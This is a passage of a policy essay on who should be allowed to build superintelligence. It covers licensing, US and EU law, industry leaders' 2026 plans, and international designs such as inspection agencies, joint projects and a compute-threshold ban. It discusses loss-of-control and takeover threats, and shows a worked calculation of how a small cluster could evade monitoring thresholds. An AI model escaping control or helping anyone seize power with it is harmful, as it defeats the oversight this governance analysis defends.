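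| Before a large training run | Reactor construction permit | A forecast of the model's abilities; protection against theft; written conditions for stopping |
| Before it uses the model internally | Reactor operating licence | A safety case that outsiders have checked; limits on who may use the model and for what |
| Before release | Aircraft design certificate | Test results within published limits; a way to withdraw the model |
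| After release | Inspections and production limits | Prompt reports of incidents; fresh approval for major changes |

A regulator could start on the first stage now, because judging managers and owners doesn't require a theory of how superintelligence might fail. The second and third stages require such a theory and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Internal use needs its own permission because a company could have a superintelligence design its successor, or help its managers seize power, without releasing it.

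The obvious objection is delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the application for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2008 and granted the licence in 2012. A regulator that slow would be examining AI models long after their developers had replaced them. An AI regulator could save time by approving a developer's managers and procedures once and then reviewing only what had changed. Automatically approving every application after, say, 30 days would be a bad way to save time, since a developer with very complicated evidence might get approval only because nobody had finished reading it.

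### Constitutional limits

An American licensing system would need a new law. Courts have become reluctant to let agencies claim broad powers under old statutes, and since 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Export control law is therefore a weak legal basis for a general licence.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may be another obstacle. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that export licences for encryption software were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because officials had too much discretion and applicants lacked adequate access to the courts. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent, and nobody knows how far judges would extend its reasoning to training an AI model. Clear criteria and quick judicial review would give a licence a better chance of surviving a court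 challenge.

Congress also may not punish a named company without a trial, although courts upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. A president would need authority from Congress to take over a laboratory. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without such authority. The government must also pay fair compensation for property it takes, so taking over OpenAI or Anthropic would be very expensive.

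### The plans of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published plans for regulation in the summer of 2026. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) finds that all three want independent outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, with the United States in charge. They disagree about how much power the government should have.

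Amodei would give a national government the most power. He published his plan on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to run mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic took a similar position in its response to the June order, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objecting to the lack of a fair and transparent legal process.

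OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Amodei's, includes an outside evaluator that cannot block a release, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical commentary on the plan from the Institute for Security and Technology. The commentary adds that most of the necessary institutions do not exist yet and that policymakers would have to create many of them. Constantin reports that all three executives want a body that can restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. Both descriptions of OpenAI's plan can be right only if an authority other than the evaluator would impose the restrictions. Altman went further in 2023, when he told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable models and take licences away from developers that broke safety standards.

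Hassabis proposed the industry-funded standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later decided to set up themselves. Under his plan, companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a July report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

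| Plan | Who tests? | Who can block a release? | Who is above the testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Qualified third parties | A government agency | The agency, under a law that Congress would have to pass |
| Altman | An outside evaluator | Not the evaluator | Largely for policymakers to settle |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body | Nobody at first, because sharing is voluntary | A federal agency, if it followed FINRA's example |

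Amodei's plan is the closest to a licence, but its main test applies to a model that already exists. To choose who builds superintelligence, the agency he proposes would also need to be able to refuse permission for training, even to a developer whose previous models had all passed.

### What the law requires now

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get a licence before building a frontier model. The closest Congress has come is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose ways of managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The bill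 has not become law. The Remote Access Security Act was also still pending when Mayer Brown wrote about it at the end of June.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They do not need the state's permission to train or release anything. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* describes both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as disclosure-based laws. Anthropic supported both, but Amodei now considers transparency insufficient for the risks.

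The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Under the Act, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act does not require it to approve the developer, its owners or its managers before work on a model starts.

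The newest body in Washington that could judge who qualifies is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, a few days after the companies signed their voluntary accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

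The Force's announced task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to describe the technology's risks and opportunities, which gives it until about the start of February 2027. These tasks do not include licensing, inspecting or stopping a developer.

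The Force could recommend such powers, but the administration has sent mixed signals about regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that officials had already admitted privately that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

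The Force deals with AI in general, despite its name. At the end of September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). If the definition covers today's chatbots, Congress will need another term for superintelligence in the stricter sense before licensing or prohibiting it.

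### Is a builder responsible if it answers to a state?

Some people would make accountability to a state a criterion in its own right. On this view, a builder qualifies because a public authority can make it stop. A company's directors answer mainly to its owners, but a government can demand records under threat of punishment, and voters can replace the government.

Answering to a national government is an incomplete criterion, because it matters which government. A Chinese developer answers to the Chinese government at least as firmly as OpenAI answers to the American one. People who would still prefer OpenAI must be relying on independent courts, free elections and a critical press, which help only if judges, voters and reporters can find out what the AI project is doing.

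A government could build superintelligence itself, which might seem the most accountable option. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A single public project could end the race between American companies, protect its secrets with military security, and delay a model without worrying about investors. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, fewer teams usually means less danger. But states would still race each other, and a national crash programme might convince other governments to start their own.

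The Manhattan Project is also a poor example of public accountability. Most members of Congress funded it without knowing what it was. Harry Truman had only a vague idea of it as vice president and was not fully briefed until almost two weeks after he became president. Meanwhile, Soviet spies were sending details to Moscow, so secrecy hid the project from the American public more effectively than from the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

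After World War II, Congress put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics complained for years that promotion interfered with safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that built superintelligence and also certified its safety would repeat an arrangement Congress rejected for reactors.

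State ownership would also put the most capable AI within reach of heads of state, who are among the people Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to attempt a coup. Ball opposes state ownership, fearing that it would eventually lead to tyranny and damage international trust.

### When the customer is also the judge

A government can have a conflict of interest even if it builds nothing. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

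Ball said that threatening a company's existence over a contract dispute was not how America should work. If the government needed computing power in an emergency, he thought it should use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first.

In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures as probable retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting when the export-control letter arrived in June. That history made it hard for officials to convince anyone that they were acting only on their concerns about Fable, though it doesn't prove that they invented those concerns.

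A government may want to buy from a supplier that puts no limits on how it uses a model, but when it judges who should build superintelligence, it should presumably value a developer that is willing to refuse. An official who does both jobs could penalise a company for the quality that makes it responsible. The government might also be lenient with a company because the armed forces depend on it.

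Congress could reduce the conflict by giving licensing to an agency that buys no AI, requiring it to publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. The agency would also need some independence from the president. In 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, and AI regulators who feared being fired might hesitate to refuse a licence to the president's allies. The Super Intelligence Force has no such separation, since it includes a Pentagon official and reports to the president.

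### What only a state can do

Defenders of state control can accept all these dangers and still point out that only a government can force a reckless developer to stop. The companies' White House accord has no stated penalties, and auditors can only report what they find. The Commerce Department, by contrast, took two frontier models offline worldwide with a letter. A government can also inspect a data centre, cut off its supply of chips and prosecute people who lie to inspectors.

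This is a strong argument for having the state enforce a decision, but a weaker one for letting the same officials write the criteria, judge the applicants and buy the product. A legislature could set the criteria, independent auditors gather the evidence, a regulator decide, and a court hear appeals. OpenAI's restructuring is a small example of such a division, because the two attorneys general who intervened were neither the company's customers nor its competitors.

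Even a well-designed national licence would give no say to most of the people it affected. When the Commerce Department acted in June, Anthropic's customers in Europe lost access too, although they had no vote in the United States. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". The department also could not have sent a binding letter to a developer in China.

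## Could an international body decide?

A national licence binds only the developers that a government can reach, but a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people everywhere. One country's refusal would also cause only a short delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

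Rival states are also unlikely to accept each other's choice of builder. Officials in Beijing and Washington can each argue that a responsible builder should go first, and regard the other side's companies as the careless ones. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology. He also criticised exclusive "small circles", according to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua, the state news agency. An American certificate for OpenAI or Anthropic would give him no reason to want Chinese developers to stand aside.

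Several proposals are meant to produce a decision that rivals could both accept. They differ on who would decide, who would build superintelligence, how anyone would check, and what would happen after a refusal.

### An inspection agency

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever predicted that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would oversee every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could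 then impose it.

Companies would still build the systems. The agency would focus on existential risk and leave national governments to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Altman and his colleagues did not explicitly list the power to forbid a training run, so the agency might have to wait until there was a system to inspect.

Under Belfield's proposal, each country would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would check that the country's rules were good enough. The agency would grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, first evaluating models and later inspecting data centres on a trial basis. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a country without certified rules could not import the most advanced AI chips.

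Belfield thinks the supply of chips is easier to watch than the supply of nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, but many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies each. The penalty would work best against countries that import their chips and cannot make their own, and China is trying hard to end its dependence on imported chips.

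The nuclear model lacks the powers an AI agency would need most. The IAEA checks what countries do with their nuclear material and can report violations to the Security Council, but it does not choose who may build a reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts five nuclear powers from the inspections it requires of other members. Two of the five, the United States and China, are the countries an AI agency would have to inspect most closely.

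Inspectors can also miss undeclared activity. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA regularly visited its declared sites, and the agency got wider powers only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed the failure. Inspecting AI would be harder in one respect, because the computing power needed for a given level of capability shrinks every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not.

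### A single joint project

OpenAI's 2023 essay also suggested that major governments could set up one project that many existing efforts would join. Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

The partner governments would decide whether to build, and the project would run at a few heavily guarded sites, where partners could watch each other. The governments could block a training run by not starting it. Such a merger would reduce the number of racing teams, which usually lowers the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

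Belfield expects such a project to be less adversarial than one led by a single state or company. The Chinese government might disagree, because a project that included America's allies and left China until last would look much like the small circles Fu criticised. China might speed up its own work in response.

Including China from the start would solve that problem, but each side would then have to share its most sensitive technology with a military rival. The nearest precedent is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France whose members include the United States, China and Russia. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea in 1985, the members signed their agreement in 2006, and research is currently scheduled to start in 2034. Fusion research is also much less useful to an army than superintelligence would be.

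A joint project would also judge its own safety, as the American Atomic Energy Commission once did. If it succeeded, whoever ran it would have the exclusive access to the system that Davidson and colleagues consider a route to a coup. Having representatives of several governments on site should make a plot harder to hide, if they can see what the managers do with the system.

### Shares for the whole world

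The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more commercial arrangement in a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more companies would build AGI, and investors around the world could own shares in them. The host government would set rules for responsible development, and legal guarantees would make it harder for that government to confiscate foreigners' shares. Bostrom thinks this is imperfect but, if AGI is close, more practical than a new treaty organisation because stock markets and company law already exist.

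Widespread ownership might reduce risk-taking in the race. A foreigner who owns part of the leading company loses less when it wins, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer risks when losing matters less to them. But governments also fear a rival's military power, and dividends would not compensate them for that.

Owning shares also doesn't guarantee a say in decisions. At Anthropic, for example, public shareholders can almost never outvote the founders. Even with one vote per share, wealthier people would have more influence. The richest tenth of adults own about three quarters of the world's wealth, and the poorest half own about 2%. The board and the host government would keep the power to refuse, so a rival state would still have to trust another country's licence.

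### Several builders, moving slowly

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that the proposed deal between the major powers centres on a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly towards superintelligence and disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, wants the process to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

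The 2023 OpenAI essay included a simpler version of this idea, an agreed limit on how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. In Gan's racing model, a common rule made the takeoff much slower and safer, which offers some support for both ideas.

Under Plan A, nobody would have to choose a single responsible builder. The governments would still have to agree on when everyone could take the next step, and a refusal would make all the companies wait. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but a better training method disclosed to inspectors and rivals could also reach a developer outside the deal.

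### A ban led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement that would put the Statement on Superintelligence into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. The council could add other countries, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

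The rules for new training runs depend on the total number of arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition prohibits the run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², the developer needs neither.

The upper limit is strict. It is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk, and about a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models.

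To enforce these limits, the coalition would trace the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

A rough calculation shows what a cheat could do below that limit:

1. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵.
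2. At that rate, they reach 10²² operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years.
3. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. After four years, that is a factor of 81.
4. The small cluster could then produce in about 18 days a model that would previously have taken it four years.

This is why the agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms for general AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections. If a country or company went ahead anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways.

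The ban could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Since the Executive Council governs the agreement, the decision to lift the ban would presumably belong to the United States, China and whichever countries they had admitted. They would then have to decide who runs the monitored project, so the ban would only postpone the choice of a builder.

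| Design | Who decides? | Who builds? | How do others check? | What does a refusal mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | National regulators, under international supervision | Companies | Audits and inspections | Limits on deployment; no advanced chips for a country without certified rules |
| Joint project | Partner governments | The project | Partners share guarded sites | The run does not start |
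| Open Global Investment | Host government and company boards | One or more companies | Host country's rules; shareholders | The host stops the company; investors can vote or sell |
| Verified slowdown | Major powers, by agreement | Several companies in several countries | Near-total disclosure | Everybody waits |
| Prohibition | Council led by the United States and China | Nobody, until the council lifts the ban | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews | Sanctions, then stronger measures |

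### What governments did in 2026

No government has yet given an international body the power to refuse a builder, but many now want to discuss a body of some kind. On 21 September the president of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. When the Dutch government published the call the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21 (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the Finnish list.

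The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a body could call a meeting, but the states attending would have to decide what to do.

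On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This is an absolute standard, but he did not propose who should judge whether a company meets it.

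Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests and a way for states to verify each other's commitments. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face feared that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while everyone else went without. He called for more open-source AI, which would be hard to reconcile with any scheme that approves only a few builders.

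The American government rejected the whole approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold (*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026).

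China's official position is more favorable to international rules. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) called a consensus on global governance urgent. A year later, Fu told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel and that developing countries should have a greater voice. He invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China promoted. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as open to oversight within the UN.

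China gives up little by offering this support while the United States is certain to object, so the support is weak evidence that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres or stop a Chinese company from training a model. An American offer of mutual inspections would be a better test of China's willingness.

After a summit in Washington that week, the two countries did announce a smaller agreement to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI planned for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). As of 17 November the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). On 9 November a group of governments and AI companies pledged in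 Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

Britain hopes to go further when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" in a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These principles would apply to all developers and would not settle which of them may build superintelligence.

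Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, would start with a national ban, which he proposes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. A British law would stop few projects, because the leading developers are American and Chinese. But it could make Britain the first member of a coalition and give other countries a text to copy.

### Would a ban need unchecked global power?

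Dean Ball and Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, attacked the Statement on Superintelligence when it came out in 2025. Their opponent Zvi Mowshowitz understands them to argue that any attempt to stop superintelligence must end in a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power", which they consider worse than the danger it would prevent. OpenAI had similarly warned in its 2023 essay that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

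Mowshowitz replied that a world authority and a race are not the only choices. The blogger Scott Alexander asked Ball why even the harsh ban Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute added that campaigners were right to oppose child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out than a ban on superintelligence. This is a good reply because a country can tolerate some illegal factories while it improves enforcement, but one successful violation of a superintelligence ban could defeat its purpose. A superintelligence ban therefore needs unusually good monitoring.

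An international body can monitor well without having unchecked power. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons enforces a nearly worldwide ban with a modest staff and no army. In 2023, its inspectors finished verifying the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Few people would call it a world government, and it could not make Syria declare all of its chemical weapons.

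Scher and colleagues' council would be more intrusive. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and propose narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built the first superintelligence under present conditions, one to ten people might control it.

The objection is more convincing against a joint project than against a ban, because the project's managers would have a superintelligence they could use against others, while officials enforcing a ban can stop people from building one but don't have one themselves. The greater risk in Scher and colleagues' design is that Washington and Beijing could agree to exempt themselves while holding everyone else to the rules. Each government has a strong reason to watch the other, but other countries would have little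 defence if the two cooperated at their expense.

### Vetoes, enforcement and speed

A body that includes rivals must decide what happens when they disagree. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union expected to lose every vote and rejected the plan. An AI agency that depended on the Security Council would have the opposite problem, because the United States or China could veto any action against itself.

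A veto is useful for some decisions and harmful for others. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, an honest judge approves a harmful project 16% of the time and a beneficial one 84% of the time. If the United States and China both had to agree before the council lifted a ban, and their errors were independent, they would approve the harmful project only 2.5% of the time and the beneficial one 71% of the time.

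Vetoes over lifting a ban therefore reduce risk but cause delay. A veto over inspections would protect members that cheat. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this by letting inspections go ahead by default. When one member demands a surprise inspection of another, only a vote by three quarters of the organisation's executive council within 12 hours can stop the inspection. An AI agreement could copy this rule, though no member of the chemical weapons treaty has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because accusing another member damages diplomatic relations.

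Enforcement against the strongest members would be harder still. Sanctions can hurt a small country, but a military strike on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. The main deterrent for each would be that the other would resume building if it did. This works only if each can detect cheating early enough to respond. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that left the agreement could move quickly by using existing chips. If the chips and the factories were destroyed, rebuilding might take that country a decade or more, but everyone would lose the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues therefore chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

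Diplomacy may also be too slow. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. The chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade to negotiate and four more years to come into force. Some people think AI could be training its own successors by the summer of 2027.

States can move much faster when the two leading powers want the same thing. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators built on years of failed talks and took less than two weeks to agree a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them. The United States and China could likewise begin with a limit on the largest training runs at known data centres, and leave secret projects and better algorithms for a later agreement.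 This limit would give any later body more time to choose a responsible builder.

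## What say should the public have?

Treaties would give governments a say in who builds superintelligence, but a catastrophe could kill people whose governments never consulted them. A patient may refuse an operation even from an excellent surgeon, because the patient is the one who might die. Perhaps everyone who would bear the risk of superintelligence also has a claim to be consulted, however capable the builder is.

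Some people at the leading companies consider that risk large. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, who called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Employees who know of such estimates and stay have at least chosen to take part, which nearly everyone else has not.

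### The right not to be put at risk

In ordinary risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, each weighted by its probability. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this lets one person's gain justify another person's danger. He starts instead from a prima facie right, meaning one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed to risk by other people. He then looks for a rule that says when they may override it:

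1. *The benefits to somebody outweigh the risk.* This would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people far away.
2. *The benefits to the exposed person outweigh the risk.* This would stop all car traffic, because a stranger's driving endangers me and does me no good.
3. *Several people share the same risk, and each gains from the arrangement.* This permits driving, but not exchanges of different risks. For example, the neighbours of two factories may each use what the other factory makes.
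4. *The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.* This permits such exchanges, but also a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and gains almost nothing.
5. *The system must also be equitable.* Hansson settles on this rule, though he calls it preliminary.

A developer can meet the first rule by showing that superintelligence would do more good than harm overall. To meet the fifth, it would have to justify the risk to each person exposed, including someone in a poor country who owns no shares in the company and may never be able to afford its products. Greater skill would reduce the risk to that person without giving them a fairer share of the benefits.

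A careful developer might answer that a careless rival would expose the public to a greater risk anyway, so the public benefits if the careful developer builds first. This is a good answer if it is true, but it assumes that somebody will build superintelligence regardless and that the careful developer can stop the careless one. Members of the public could reasonably object to the developer deciding both points for them.

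Hansson's rule doesn't require anyone to ask the person exposed to a risk. He rejects actual consent as a test because it would let everyone veto everyone else's driving and heating, and society would come to a standstill. The view that people are entitled to be asked therefore needs another argument.

### Who counts as affected?

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes the idea that people should have some influence over the collective decisions that affect them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, uses this idea to question why only a country's own citizens vote in its elections. Neighbours once affected each other far more often, more deeply and in more ways than distant strangers did, so it made sense for them to decide things together. Now that governments and companies strongly affect people on other continents, Goodin thinks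 distance is a poor guide to who should vote.

The all-affected principle gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, while a rival principle gives one to everyone a law claims to bind. The two would produce different electorates for decisions about superintelligence. An American licensing law would mostly bind American developers, but a licence granted in error could kill people anywhere, so the all-affected principle would give the whole world a vote.

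Goodin says that these principles only determine who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting. Whether people should vote on a matter at all needs a separate argument. There is a strong case for voting on superintelligence, because nobody could opt out of a catastrophe or reverse one.

People also disagree about whether everyone affected should have an equal say. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* contrasts equal participation with influence proportional to each person's stake. Everyone would die in an extinction, which suggests that everyone should have equal influence. But a child would lose more years than a pensioner, and someone with an incurable disease might gain more from a quick success than either. There is no agreed way to measure these stakes, so equal votes are probably the only practical choice.

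### Expertise, vetoes, future people and delay

Most people know little about how AI works, and voting does not reliably make up for this. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority voting magnifies individual voters' tendency to be right or wrong. If 1,001 voters each independently have a 52% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if each voter's chance is 48%, that falls to about 10%.

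This is a good reason not to hold a vote on whether a safety method works, but a weaker one for excluding the public from deciding how much risk is worth taking, since engineers have no special authority over what other people's lives are worth. Hansson adds that experts make mistakes, and that it is not irrational for outsiders to allow for this. In his example, a man has checked a revolver and would say he knows it is empty, but he can still sensibly refuse if somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger.

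A claim to a say is much weaker than a claim to a veto, so it does not require unanimous consent, which is impossible among eight billion people. The danger of majority voting is that most people could accept a risk for benefits that a minority will never receive. Hansson's demand for an equitable system could limit what a majority may approve.

Future people cannot vote, but they would never exist if a catastrophe killed everyone, and they would lose a great deal if humanity gave up a safe superintelligence for ever. Since 2016, Wales has had a future generations commissioner who can advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. Another way to protect future people is to prefer decisions they could reverse, such as a ban on building superintelligence, to decisions that risk extinction.

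The objection from delay is the hardest to answer, because people who die waiting for a cure cannot reverse that either. A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost:

1. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population.
2. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every one of these deaths as soon as it arrived.
3. A year's delay would then save lives among people now alive only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.
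4. If the chance of extinction started at 10%, a delay of more than about 13 years would cost more lives than it saved, even if it removed the whole risk.

If superintelligence would prevent only a quarter of deaths, the figure in step 3 falls to about 0.19 points and the limit in step 4 rises to about 53 years. Counting future generations would justify much longer delays. So the cost of delay is a serious argument against a permanent ban, but a fairly weak one against waiting a few years for productive safety research. Nor is it a reason to exclude the public, since people who are ill would have votes too.

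### What Americans say about superintelligence

Most surveys about superintelligence come from the United States, and several sponsors have a position on the subject. The Future of Life Institute, the Statement's organiser, paid for one of the largest and summarised it in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that conducted the survey, published the details in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and they also read lists of its possible benefits and risks.

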